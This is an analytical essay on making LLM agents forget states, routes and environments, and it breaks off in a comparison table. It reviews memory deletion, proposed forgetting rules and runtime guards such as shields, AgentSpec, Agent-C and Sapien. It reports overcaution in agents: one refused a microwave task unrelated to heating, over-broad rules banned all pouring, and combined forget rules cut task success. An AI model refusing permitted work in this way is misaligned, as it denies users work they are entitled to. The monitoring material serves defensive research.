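For a chat assistant, the unchanged environment can be the user's chat history. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT's "Delete and turn off memory" option deletes the remembered information shown in the memory summary but leaves past chats in place. If the user turns memory back on, ChatGPT can draw on those chats again.

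For example, a user might mention a medical condition in a chat about holiday insurance, then later delete the memory summary, turn memory off and turn it back on a month later. The old chat still mentions the condition, so when the system again selects details that seem useful, it can store the condition again without the user repeating it.

OpenAI tells users who want to remove a saved memory fully to delete both the memory and the chat in which they first shared the information. It also tells them to remove the information from any other chats, files and connected apps where it appears. For example, ChatGPT can draw on Gmail if the user connects it. In effect, users who follow this advice remove the information from the agent's environment so that the agent can't find it again.

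ChatGPT also offers a "Don't mention this again" option, which reduces future references to a piece of information but does not delete the source.

The help page does not give a figure for how often ChatGPT rebuilds memories from retained chats, or explain whether ChatGPT treats a detail differently if the user has deleted it before.

### The missing experiment

Ye and colleagues argue that deletion alone is insufficient, but they never test it alone. In each of their unlearning tests, the agent loses its records and also receives an instruction that changes its behaviour. They vary how they produce the instruction, and one version just passes the owner's request to the agent. Their results therefore cannot show how much the instruction adds to deletion.

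Other tests stop too early to show whether an agent reacquires what was deleted. Wang and colleagues have an agent store medical questions and answers, use them, delete some and then search for the deleted ones. The share of searches that find a deleted item falls from 100% to 0%, but the agent never encounters the material again. In their survey, Xu and colleagues note that the test of planted secrets in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* did not check whether the secrets came back during later use.

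*AfterDeleteBench* comes closest to testing this. When memory held only raw records, with no summaries, the agent never recovered a secret once its record was deleted, as one would expect if nothing exposes the agent to the secret again. The benchmark also tested what happens when an agent recovers a secret from leftover records and writes it back to memory. In one set of tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised the number of secrets the model produced in a new session from 64 to all 76. The other two models showed little or no increase. But the agent always recovered the secret from what remained in memory, never by going back to the original source.

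A direct test would run five versions of the same agent through the same long series of tasks, letting each version write to memory and see the whole environment.

| Version | Records of the target | Rule against returning | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Kept | No | Visits before any forgetting |
| Deletion only | Deleted | No | Reacquisition after deletion |
| Rule only | Kept | Yes | The effect of the rule by itself |
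| Deletion and rule | Deleted | Yes | The combination that Ye and colleagues use |
| Reference agent | Never existed | No | Visits by an agent new to the target |

The tasks should include some where the target lies on the best route, some where it is one of several options and some where it is irrelevant. After each run, the researchers would check whether the agent visited the target, whether it wrote a new record and whether it completed the task. If *p* is as low as 1%, they would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one return.

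Researchers would also need to distinguish reacquisition from residue, which they could do by changing a detail of the target after the deletion. Suppose cabinet 6 held a mug when the agent first opened it, and the researchers replace the mug with a plate. If a later record lists a plate, the agent has been back, but if it lists a mug, something survived the deletion.

The most informative comparison is between the deletion-only agent and the reference agent. If both often go to the target, deletion has worked as well as it can, and only a rule or a change to the environment will keep the target out of memory. If both rarely go there, a rule adds little and may make other tasks harder. If the deletion-only agent goes there more often than the reference agent, something left in its memory is probably causing it to return.

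## Rules against revisiting states, trajectories and environments

If an agent would find the target again even after a perfect deletion, its owner needs a rule about what the agent may do in future. Ye and colleagues write such rules as equations, with a separate set for each size of forget target. Taken literally, the equations require some things that no agent can do and omit others that an owner would want.

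### The nine conditions

Each kind of target has three conditions: one erases the memory, one constrains the agent's behaviour and one preserves everything else. The table lists them with simplified subscripts.

| | Forget a state | Forget a trajectory | Forget an environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the memory | *Mem*′(*s*) = ∅ for every *s* in *S*ᵤ | *Mem*′(*τ*) = ∅ | *Mem*′(*s*) = ∅ for every *s* in *S* |
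| Constrain the behaviour | *T*(*s*′ ∣ *s*, *a*; *Mem*′) = 0 for every *s*′ in *S*ᵤ | *T*(*s*′ ∣ *s*, *a*; *Mem*′) = 0 for every step of *τ* | *R*(*s*, *π*(*s*; *Mem*′)) < *R*(*s*, *π*(*s*; *Mem*)) for every *s* in *S* |
| Preserve the rest | *T*(*s*′ ∣ *s*, *a*; *Mem*′) = *T*(*s*′ ∣ *s*, *a*; *Mem*) for every *s*′ outside *S*ᵤ | The same equation for every *s*′ outside *τ* | *R*(*s*, *π*(*s*; *Mem*′)) = *R*(*s*, *π*(*s*; *Mem*)) for every *s* outside *S* |

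- *s* is a state, *a* is an action and *s*′ is the state that follows.
- *S*ᵤ is the set of states to forget, *τ* is the trajectory to forget (not a step number, as it was for selective replay) and *S* is the set of all states in the environment to forget.
- *Mem* is the agent's memory before forgetting and *Mem*′ is its memory afterwards. *Mem*′(*s*) stands for the entries about *s*, and ∅ means that there are none.
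- *T*(*s*′ ∣ *s*, *a*; *Mem*′) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to *s*′, for an agent with memory *Mem*′.
- *π*(*s*; *Mem*) is the action that the policy chooses in *s*, given the memory.
- *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in *s*.

After forgetting a state, the agent should have no record of it and no chance of moving into it, and all its other moves should be as likely as before. The conditions for forgetting an environment require the agent to earn less reward than before in every state of that environment and the same as before everywhere else, but they don't restrict where it can move.

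### Banning a state

In the three-by-three grid, the agent starts at middle left, the goal is at middle right and the owner has erased the centre. The state rule bans the four moves into the centre, one from each neighbouring cell, so the agent must go through the top or bottom row, which takes four moves instead of two.

The equation for this rule oddly sets a transition probability in *T* to zero, although Ye and colleagues themselves write that they cannot enforce forgetting by altering transition probabilities. In a later proof they treat *T* as the environment's own dynamics, which are the same for the agent that has forgotten and for the reference agent. A step to the right from middle left ends in the centre whatever the agent remembers, so satisfying the equation would in effect require a wall between the two.

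A more sensible reading puts the zero in the policy. Writing *π*(*a* ∣ *s*; *Mem*′) for the probability that the agent chooses action *a* in state *s*, the condition becomes

*π*(*a* ∣ *s*; *Mem*′) = 0 whenever *T*(*s*′ ∣ *s*, *a*) > 0 for some *s*′ in *S*ᵤ.

In other words, the agent never chooses an action that could take it to a forgotten state. This fits the paper's description of its method as inhibiting any such action.

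The preservation condition must then be reinterpreted too. If *T* belongs to the environment, the condition is automatically true and protects nothing. If the condition applies to the agent's choices, it cannot hold exactly at middle left. The agent used to move right there every time, and the probabilities of its moves must add up to 1, so when the probability of "right" falls to 0, that of "up" or "down" must rise. An owner presumably wants the agent to keep completing its other tasks, and Ye and colleagues use the success rate as their measure in experiments.

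Sometimes that is impossible. If walls fill the top-middle and bottom-middle cells, every route to the goal runs through the centre, so the state rule makes the goal unreachable. The preservation equation would not reflect this loss, because a move from the centre to the goal still works as before, even though the agent can never make it. In a real house, the erased place might be the only hallway to the bathroom. The owner can then either give up the tasks beyond it or let the robot pass through without recording anything there.

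### Banning a sequence

The trajectory rule forbids the agent from going through middle left, centre and middle right in that order, which Ye and colleagues call the "predetermined sequence". The agent may still visit each cell. It may step from the centre to the goal if it entered the centre from the top-middle cell, but not if it entered from middle left.

The shortest permitted route takes four moves under both rules, but the trajectory rule allows eight such routes, compared with two under the state rule. Six of the eight pass through the centre. One of these goes up, right, down into the centre and then right to the goal.

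Taken literally, the equation bans far more than this. It sets each step of the trajectory to zero separately. The agent could then never move from middle left to the centre, even if it turned down afterwards, and could never move from the centre to the goal, even if it had come from above. Only the two routes that avoid the centre would remain, which for this task makes the trajectory rule identical to the state rule. To match the text, the zero should apply only to the last step, and only when the earlier steps have just happened:

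*π*(right ∣ centre, entered from middle left; *Mem*′) = 0.

The preservation condition also has a gap. It covers only states outside the trajectory, so it does not protect the move from the top middle into the centre, which the text clearly allows.

It is also unclear whether the steps have to be consecutive. Suppose the agent goes from middle left to the centre, up to the top-middle cell, back to the centre and then to the goal. It has visited the three cells in order, with a detour. If detours count, an agent that starts at middle left can never finish once it has entered the centre, because reaching the goal would complete the sequence.

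The robot's route from the living room to the medicine cabinet revealed its owner's condition. A rule against repeating that route would be safer if it also covered routes with detours, because an intruder could draw much the same conclusion if the robot stopped in the kitchen on the way. But with no time limit, the rule would also stop the robot from visiting the cabinet at any point after it had been in the living room. Whoever writes the rule has to decide how long a sequence can last, for instance a single task.

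Permitted visits can even rebuild the deleted records. The memory holds one entry per step, and the owner deleted the entries for moving right from middle left and moving right from the centre. On one later run, the agent enters the centre from middle left and then moves up, which restores the first entry. On another, it enters the centre from above and moves right, which restores the second. Both runs obey the rule, but the memory again contains both deleted entries. If entries have no times or run numbers, the new ones look the same as the originals.

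### Doing worse in an environment

If the owner wants the agent to forget the whole grid, the equations require lower rewards in every cell. The reward for a single move cannot fall in this grid, because every move subtracts one point, whatever its direction. The condition makes sense only for the total reward over a run, which is lower if, for example, the agent takes six moves to reach the goal instead of two.

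Lower rewards do not keep the agent out of the environment or stop it from making new records there. Ye and colleagues count environment forgetting in their grid world as successful if the agent takes more steps than before. With GPT-4o-Mini, the average rose from 20.5 to 57.4 steps in the forgotten environment and stayed at about 20.6 in others. The longer runs give the agent nearly three times as many chances to record what it sees.

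The condition can also conflict with its stated purpose, which is to make the agent behave as if it had never seen the environment. A newcomer that can see the whole three-by-three grid would immediately take the two-move route and do as well as an experienced agent, so forcing the agent to do worse would make it less like a newcomer.

In AlfWorld, Ye and colleagues use the same name for a different rule, which requires the agent to avoid tasks in a whole category of environments, such as those that contain a bed. This is closer to a state rule that covers every state, and it would better suit the delivery drone and its restricted airspace.

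### Enforcement outside the model

Ye and colleagues give these rules to the model as prompts, which the next section covers. The alternative is a separate program that checks each action before it takes effect. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives the main argument for this. Training a model to behave safely makes violations less likely but cannot rule them out, because the model's choices are probabilistic. A fixed rule in ordinary code gives the same answer every time.

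In reinforcement learning this approach is called shielding. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted it from earlier work on monitoring other kinds of systems. Their shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or after, by replacing the chosen action if it is unsafe. The replacement version works even with an agent whose policy is already fixed, so it would suit an owner who cannot retrain the language model.

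In one test, a robot in a nine-by-nine grid had to visit coloured regions in a set order. It was not allowed to hit a wall or stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Computing the shield took two seconds. Only the agents without a shield broke the rules and lost points for it, and the shielded agents tended to learn faster.

A shield that replaces actions does not necessarily teach the agent to stop choosing them. Alshiekh and colleagues note that unsafe actions may remain part of the final policy, so the shield has to stay on after training. The same would apply to a forget target, because the agent may go straight back to it if the owner switches the shield off.

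### Working backwards from the target

Banning moves into a cell keeps the agent out only if every move goes as planned. Suppose the top-middle cell is icy, and an agent that tries to leave it in any direction may slide down into the forbidden centre cell instead. An agent that reaches the icy cell has not broken the rule yet, but it no longer has a safe move. The program can find such cells in advance by working backwards from the forbidden cell.

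1. It starts with a set *U* that contains only the target, here the centre.
2. It looks for cells outside *U* where every available move could end in *U*. The icy cell is one, so it joins the set.
3. It repeats the search with the larger set until there is nothing to add. From the top-left and top-right cells the agent can still move down safely, so the search stops here.
4. It bans every move that could end in *U*.

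In symbols, the search starts from *U*₀ = *S*ᵤ and repeats

*U*ₖ₊₁ = *U*ₖ ∪ {*s* : for every *a*, *T*(*s*′ ∣ *s*, *a*) > 0 for some *s*′ in *U*ₖ}.

The agent may no longer enter the top-middle cell, so it takes the route along the bottom. If the bottom-middle cell were icy too, there would be no safe route left and the agent could not reach the goal.

Alshiekh and colleagues do this by treating the problem as a game in which the environment always responds in the worst possible way. One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to two litres flow in every second while the valve is open, and once open it must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because another six litres could arrive before the valve can close.

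The calculation needs a model of the environment that covers which outcomes are possible, though not their exact probabilities. Alshiekh and colleagues call this requirement the main downside of their approach. A map of a kitchen may be good enough for a household robot, but an agent that browses the web has no comparable map because a link can redirect anywhere.

Planning for the worst case also becomes too strict when almost any action has some small chance of going wrong. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a probability threshold instead. Its monitor learns from past runs how often an agent moves from one type of situation to another, such as from the stove being off to it being on. It then estimates the chance that the agent will stay safe and steps in when this falls below a level the user has set.

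In tests with household agents, a version of the monitor that prompted the agent to think again cut unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed about 80% as many tasks as an unmonitored one. A version that halted the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with the first version. Experts still had to define which situations counted as unsafe.

A threshold is a weaker guarantee of forgetting than it may appear, because one visit is enough to create a new record. Even if the monitor lets the agent reach the target on only 1% of runs, the agent is more likely than not to reach it at least once in 100 runs.

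### Tracking a sequence

To enforce a trajectory rule, the program has to store only part of the agent's history. For a sequence of consecutive steps, a small automaton is enough. It has a few numbered states (three for the grid) and moves between them as the agent moves.

| Automaton state | Meaning | Agent enters middle left | Agent enters centre | Agent tries to enter middle right | Agent enters another cell |
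|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No part of the sequence under way | Go to 1 | Stay at 0 | Allow, stay at 0 | Stay at 0 |
| 1 | Agent is at middle left | Stay at 1 | Go to 2 | Allow, go to 0 | Go to 0 |
| 2 | Agent came to the centre from middle left | Go to 1 | Stay at 2 | Block | Go to 0 |

The agent begins at middle left, so the automaton begins in state 1. If the agent goes right, the automaton moves to state 2 and blocks the next step to the right. If the agent goes up first and reaches the centre from above, the automaton is in state 0 and lets it through to the goal. A longer sequence needs one automaton state for each place in it.

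The program has to save the automaton's state along with the agent's. Otherwise, if the agent restarts while it is in the centre, the automaton would go back to state 0, which would let the agent move on to the goal.

A rule that restricts only the current state does not require tracking earlier steps. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the automaton representing such a rule has a single state, apart from an error state. The limit on how long an agent can stand on a bomb, however, requires counting steps.

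This kind of monitor is also limited in what it can enforce. *VIGIL* (2026), which describes a rule language for agents, cites a result by the computer scientist Fred Schneider that a monitor watching a run can enforce safety properties that an automaton can recognise. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, so any violation occurs at a definite point in the run. The state and trajectory rules qualify, but the environment rule does not, because it compares the agent's rewards with those it earned before forgetting, and no single action violates it.

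### Rule systems for LLM agents

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is one of several recent systems that apply these ideas to LLM agents. It introduces a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. To keep an agent away from cabinet 6, a rule could trigger when the agent is about to open something, check whether the object is cabinet 6, and stop the agent if it is. A rule can also ask the user for permission, carry out a different action or have the model reconsider.

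One test of the system used a simulated household agent given hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The agent carried out 0% to 79% of these instructions without rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none with rules. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with the rules. Each check took about one millisecond, compared with roughly ten seconds for an average run. For an agent that writes and runs code, the rules stopped over 90% of unsafe executions.

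The researchers wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the hazards, so they knew what to look for. An owner with a forget request often knows this too, because the request names the target. But the tests covered hazards rather than forgotten places, and did not measure whether an agent builds up new records of something over many runs.

AgentSpec passes the run so far to each check, so someone could program a trajectory rule in it. Other systems have rule languages with built-in ways to specify the order of actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks every proposed tool call against the full record of earlier calls. One of its rules requires a shop's assistant to confirm a customer's identity before looking up an order. If the model proposes a call that breaks a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate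 a different call.

The table shows how often agents built on open-weight models followed the rules in retail and airline tests.

| Guard | Rules followed |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| DynaGuard (a language model judges the output) | 74% |
| AgentSpec | 82% |
| Agent-C | 100% |

Agent-C also raised the share of tasks that agents completed within the rules. On the retail tasks, an agent using the open model Qwen3-32B reached 53% with Agent-C, 37% with AgentSpec and 26% with no guard. Part of this gain comes from the definition, since a task completed by breaking a rule does not count. The perfect score measures compliance with the rules as the researchers formalised them, so Agent-C would still get it if a rule described the wrong sequence.

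Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, argue that a plain list of permitted tools is too crude. If a user asks an agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the list must include the tool for sending money, which would let the agent send any amount to anyone. *Sapien* instead uses an automaton that requires the agent to read the transactions first, then permits a payment only to a sender and for an amount found in those transactions.

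Sapien's policies ruled out 62–85% of attacks on Toolathlon, a set of long tasks, even when an attacker fully controlled the agent. Lists of permitted tools ruled out about half as many. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with Sapien as without it.

Sapien would need changes to enforce forgetting. A language model writes a new policy for each task from the user's prompt, so a permanent ban on a route would have to go into every policy or into a separate check. Like any guard that only blocks actions, Sapien also cannot make an agent continue once it has given up, so someone has to test whether the preservation conditions hold.

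*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether existing security benchmarks contain enough information to evaluate trajectory rules, which span several steps. One such rule is that any irreversible action on an object needs earlier approval for that same object. A benchmark that records only the final action cannot show whether an agent followed this rule.

### Blocking memory writes

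An agent can record a place without going there. In the grid it can see every cell, so it could walk round the centre and still write a note about it. A user or a tool could also mention the target. The behaviour condition does not cover these cases, and the memory condition covers them only if it applies permanently, not just at the moment of deletion. To enforce it permanently, the program has to check what the agent writes to memory.

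Checking only what the agent reads from memory is less reliable. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) studied memory systems that mark an outdated record as revoked but keep it. In one scenario, a revoked policy let a single reviewer approve a software release, and a newer policy did not. On the two systems that returned revoked records with their status visible, agents acted on the old policy in 43% of trials. A filter that hid revoked records reduced this to zero in 1,620 trials.

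The filter worked less well once agents could write to memory. The researchers took runs on one system, Graphiti, in which an agent had followed the old policy, and stored a record of the agent's decision. They then gave related tasks to new agents, with the filter on. When the researchers wrote the decision directly into memory, the new agents took the unsafe action in 72–83% of runs. When they used Graphiti's normal process for selecting what to keep, it discarded most of these records and the figure was 7.5–13%. The filter did not hide the new record because nothing marked it as revoked.

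A check at the point of writing could catch such a record, provided it can identify what the record is about. *ElephantBroker* (2026), a memory system for agents, avoids duplicates by comparing each new fact with the closest existing entry and skipping the new fact if the two are too similar in meaning. This check would not prevent reacquisition, because deletion removes the entry that the new fact would match. To use it for forgetting, the system would have to keep some representation of the deleted fact, which would itself be a trace of the target. Any list of banned items has the same problem.

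*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) stores each fact under a label such as "payments-service/database". When someone deletes a fact, the system leaves a tombstone, a note that records the label and the deletion but not the value. It also blocks the deleted conversation events by their identifiers, so a replay after a crash cannot load them again.

If the user states a deleted fact again, LEDGER stores it as new. That suits a user who wants the agent to use an erased address again. But the system's general rules also let tool results and documents introduce facts, so it would presumably store the address if the agent came across it in an old invoice. LEDGER already records the source of every fact, so a stricter version could accept a deleted fact only from the user.

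### Recognising the same target under another description

All these methods depend on recognising the target when the agent approaches it or writes about it. This is fairly easy in AlfWorld, where cabinet 6 is always called "cabinet 6". Outside AlfWorld, a person might call it "the cabinet next to the fridge", and a robot with a camera sees only a door. LEDGER can fail to recognise the same target under a different label. It treats "inventory" and "inventory-service" as two different things, so a tombstone for one would not cover the other.

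Language models can match descriptions more flexibly, but they sometimes miss tasks they should reject and sometimes reject tasks they should allow. Ye and colleagues told agents to forget tasks that involve heating. An agent using Claude 3 Haiku still put a "hot" mug in a cabinet because it missed that it would need to heat the mug first. Another, using GPT-4o-Mini, refused to place an object in a microwave, although the task did not involve heating it.

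Wang, Poskitt and Sun found similar errors when OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for AgentSpec. The model's rules stopped 87% of risky code but tended to miss sensitive files that were not among the examples it had seen. Its rule against dangerous pouring banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

Even a small rate of missed targets matters over many runs. If an agent approaches the target on 20% of runs and the check misses it 5% of the time, the agent gets through on 1% of runs, as in the threshold example. This assumes the misses are independent. If the check always fails on one name that the agent often meets, the agent will get through much sooner.

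A stable identifier avoids much of the problem. A robot can use map coordinates, which stay the same even if the place's name changes, and a file system can resolve different paths to the same file. Web pages are harder because someone can copy the same text to a new address. The program may then recognise the page only after the agent has opened it, which is too late to prevent the visit but early enough to keep the text out of memory.

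## Giving the rule to the agent as a prompt

A program that checks every action needs access to the software around the agent. Ye and colleagues instead write the rule into the agent's prompt, which works even for an owner who can only send text to the model. Because it is difficult to find wording that the model will follow, they train a second, smaller language model, the conversion model, to turn a request to forget something into instructions for the agent.

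### Training the conversion model

The conversion model starts as a copy of GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small open model from 2021. The owner can change its weights but not those of the agent's own model. Training has four steps.

1. The owner gives the conversion model a request several times (three in the main experiments), and each time it writes a candidate prompt.
2. The agent attempts its task with each candidate in turn. If it avoids the forget target, the candidate counts as a success, and otherwise as a failure.
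3. The program pairs every successful candidate with every failed one. Two successes and one failure give two pairs, while three successes give none.
4. The conversion model trains on these pairs, which makes it more likely to write prompts like the successful ones.

Training minimises the loss

*L* = −E[log *σ*(*β* log(*C*(*y*₊ ∣ *x*) / *B*(*y*₊ ∣ *x*)) − *β* log(*C*(*y*₋ ∣ *x*) / *B*(*y*₋ ∣ *x*)))].

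- *x* is the request, *y*₊ a successful prompt and *y*₋ a failed one.
- *C*(*y* ∣ *x*) is the probability that the conversion model writes prompt *y* in response to *x*, and *B*(*y* ∣ *x*) is the same probability for the original GPT-Neo.
- *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- *β* controls how far the conversion model may move away from GPT-Neo.
- E is the average over all pairs.

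Direct preference optimisation, a common way to train language models on people's preferences, uses the same loss. Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log *σ*(0), or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the successful prompt and halves that of the failed one, then with *β* = 1 the expression inside *σ* is log 2 − log ½ = log 4. This gives *σ* = 0.8 and a loss of about 0.22.

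The method needs failures to learn from, and a candidate fails when the agent goes to the target. Training therefore requires the agent to revisit what its owner wants forgotten. The owner would presumably want to run the training in a simulation or with the agent's memory switched off.

### The "cabinet 6" prompt

In one of the paper's examples, a household agent has to put a cool mug in a cabinet. The conversion model is given the role of an expert in designing prompts for household agents, and the question is how to change the agent's prompt so that the agent completely avoids cabinet 6. The conversion model's answer is to remove cabinet 6 from the prompt's list of receptacles, so that the agent no longer considers it.

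This method gives the answer to the agent's model as text, and that text names cabinet 6. Anyone who reads the prompt can see which cabinet the owner wanted the agent to forget. If a program edited the list instead, the model would never see that option.

In the trajectory example, the prompt is an instruction to search the farthest places, such as the fridge or the garbage can, before the more relevant cabinets. This makes the old route less likely without describing it, but it doesn't forbid the route, and it also slows other searches.

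To make the agent forget an environment, the prompt lists objects that identify the room, including a bed, a desk and several drawers, and tells the agent to skip the task if it sees them. This would work poorly for the delivery drone, whose owner worried that someone could learn about the industrial zone from the prompt history. A similar prompt would add a description of the zone to that history.

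### Results on four platforms

Ye and colleagues tested the method on two platforms where the agent moves around and two where it does not. In GridWorld, which they built, the agent collects treasures in a grid with obstacles. AlfWorld is the simulated home. The other two are HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

The table shows, for each of three models, how often the agent avoided the target on its first attempt. The last column shows the agent's success rate with GPT-4o-mini before and after forgetting.

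| Forget target | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B | Success rate (GPT-4o-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld: a cell | 97% | 98% | 99% | 100% → 100% |
| GridWorld: a trajectory | 97% | 97% | 98% | 100% → 100% |
| AlfWorld: an item | 98% | 85% | 93% | 95% → 93% |
| AlfWorld: a trajectory | 100% | 85% | 97% | 91% → 88% |
| AlfWorld: a category of tasks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85% → 83% |
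| HotPotQA: a question | 100% | 0% | 100% | 86% → 83% |
| HotPotQA: a category of questions | 100% | 67% | 86% | 85% → 78% |
| HumanEval: a problem | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% → 94% |
| HumanEval: a category of problems | 100% | 80% | 86% | 92% → 88% |

The paper's main measure, unlearning efficacy, counts a target as forgotten if the agent succeeds within five attempts. By that measure, every figure in the table rises to at least 98%. The agent using Claude 3 Haiku scores 100% on the single HotPotQA question, although it failed to forget it on the first attempt. The first attempt matters more to an owner who wants to prevent reacquisition.

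Avoiding a cell in GridWorld made runs only slightly longer. With GPT-4o-mini, the average rose from 20.1 to 22.4 steps in the affected grid and stayed at about 20 in others. Forgetting ten cells raised the average to 28.8 steps. Forgetting a whole grid nearly tripled the number of steps with all three models, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the agent exploring at random.

Writing the rule as Python code instead worked in 89–90% of cases for GridWorld cells, and showing the agent examples of the desired behaviour worked in 76–82%. In AlfWorld, agents prompted with examples completed only 7–40% of their tasks even before they had to forget an item, so the comparison with examples is not very informative there.

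In a more realistic simulation of a house, a robot told to forget a door consistently avoided it, and a robot told to forget a route found other routes. The paper shows these results as maps of where the robot went, without success rates.

All three agent models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. Newer models would probably follow these prompts more reliably, but the results do not show by how much.

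### How much the conversion model adds

Ye and colleagues removed or weakened parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones matter. The table gives the share of targets that the GPT-4o-mini agent forgot within five attempts. The targets were single states in GridWorld and AlfWorld, and whole categories in the other two.

| Version | GridWorld | AlfWorld | HotPotQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
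| Full method | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Conversion model without training | 88% | 89% | 88% | 90% |
| No conversion model | 75% | 84% | 90% | 87% |
| One candidate prompt per request | 72% | 81% | 88% | 85% |

Training the conversion model helped on every platform, and its size also mattered. Pythia-2.8B, another open model, did about as well as GPT-Neo, but GPT-2 Medium, with 345 million parameters, reached only 81–86%. Generating five candidates instead of three made almost no difference.

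The version without a conversion model is a weak baseline. It passes the owner's request straight to the agent, but the requests are written as questions for a prompt designer, such as how to modify the agent's prompt so that it avoids cabinet 6. An agent mid-task may not be able to act on such a question. The experiments do not test a plain rule addressed to the agent, such as "Do not open cabinet 6", or a prompt written by a stronger model. Either might work as well as the trained conversion model, without the need to train one.

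The result for one candidate is also hard to interpret. A single candidate is either a success or a failure, so it can't form a pair, and the procedure as described gives the conversion model nothing to train on. This version should therefore match the untrained model, but it did so only on HotPotQA and was worse on the other three platforms.

### Forgetting too little or too much

When the rule is given as a prompt, what it covers depends on how the agent's model interprets it. As the earlier mistakes with the hot mug and the microwave showed, the model can apply a rule about heating too narrowly or too broadly. Over-caution can lower the agent's success rate. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate fell from 88% to 71% when the researchers wrote the rule against heating tasks as Python code.

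With rules in ordinary language, the agent completed fewer tasks when it had to forget more than one thing. After forgetting two categories of AlfWorld tasks, the agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 70% of tasks, down from 85%. Forgetting one category had lowered its completion rate by only two points. The drop was smaller with the other models, from 95% to 92% with Llama and from 73% to 69% with Claude. After the agent had to forget two environments, its completion rate fell from 91% to 78% with Llama and from 93% to 84% with GPT-4o-mini.

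Ye and colleagues call this over-unlearning and think the models interpreted the combined instructions too broadly. They suggest Claude was less prone to over-unlearning because it followed the instructions less strictly.

The type of target seems to matter as well as the number. Forgetting ten GridWorld cells at once still worked in 97–98% of cases. A cell has exact coordinates, whereas a category such as "heating" requires the model to judge, for every new task, whether an action falls under the rule. This could become a problem for an agent in long use, because each new request adds another rule to the prompt.

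### The theoretical bound

Ye and colleagues also offer a proof that an agent with a well-trained conversion model behaves almost exactly like the reference agent. They measure the difference by the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. If *P* is the behaviour of the agent after forgetting and *P*ᵣ that of the reference agent, the theorem states that

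*d*(*P* ‖ *P*ᵣ) ≤ *Lε*.

Here *L* is a constant, unrelated to the loss above, and *ε* measures how far the conversion model falls short of an ideal one. As training improves the conversion model, *ε* should approach zero, and the two agents should become indistinguishable.

1. Training brings the conversion model's prompts close to those that an ideal conversion model would write, within *ε*.
2. Similar prompts lead the agent's model to similar actions. *L* limits how much a small difference between prompts can grow.
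3. With the ideal prompts, the agent acts like the reference agent.

The third part assumes most of what the theorem is supposed to establish. Ye and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that ideal prompts perfectly achieve the goal of forgetting. But training rewards a prompt when the agent avoids the target, and never compares the agent with a reference agent.

The two standards can differ. Suppose an agent new to the kitchen would open cabinet 6 on one run in three. The best prompt by the training standard makes the agent avoid it every time. For this choice, the KL divergence of the prompted agent from the new one is log(1 ÷ ⅔), or about 0.41. According to the theorem, the divergence should be zero, but better training can't reduce it because the prompt is already optimal by the training standard.

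The first part also has an algebraic problem. The derivation finds that the divergence equals *β* times the average of *r* − *r**, where *r* and *r** are the rewards for the actual and ideal conversion models. The next line replaces this with 1/*β* times the average of *r** − *r*, which reverses the sign. A KL divergence is never negative, so the first expression can't be negative either, and the *ε* in the theorem would be zero or less. The supporting proof that training converges treats the conversion model as linear in its parameters, but a neural network is not linear in its parameters.

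The method may still work, but the evidence for it is experimental. That evidence includes a test in which an adversary tries to infer from the agent's behaviour what it has forgotten.

### A less favourable test

Shi and Wang argue for changing the agent's weights rather than prompting it to forget. They tested prompting on AlfWorld and found that it worked poorly. They recorded one trajectory for each of 3,553 tasks and told the agent not to repeat it. They then ran each task five times and counted how often the agent repeated the recorded actions exactly.

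In the first test, each prompt contained only the trajectory for the task at hand.

| Type of task | Exact repetition before | After | Success rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean an object and put it away | 33.9% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 92.2% |
| Heat an object and put it away | 26.6% | 25.3% | 91.1% | 93.7% |
| Cool an object and put it away | 19.7% | 18.2% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Move an object | 32.8% | 31.7% | 96.1% | 96.6% |
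| Move two objects | 10.7% | 11.0% | 83.9% | 83.2% |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 5.5% | 5.8% | 74.4% | 80.5% |

Putting the rule in the prompt changed the agent's behavior little. Exact repetition fell by at most 4.5 percentage points, and it rose slightly for two types of task.

In the second test, a single prompt listed 50 forbidden trajectories. Across all tasks, exact repetition fell from 22.8% to 9.2%, but the success rate also fell, from 88% to 77%. Cooling tasks fared worst, with success falling from 84% to 62%.

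Shi and Wang describe the second result as a further loss of effectiveness, but the agent repeated fewer trajectories. Failed tasks may account for part of the reduction, since a failed run can't reproduce a successful trajectory. They probably don't account for all of it, because repetitions also fell from about 26% of successful runs to 12%, assuming every exact repetition was a successful run. The longer prompt seems to have changed the agent's behaviour in general, reducing both repetition and task success.

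These results look hard to reconcile with the near-perfect scores above, but the two studies tested different things.

| | Ye and colleagues | Shi and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's model | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku or Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
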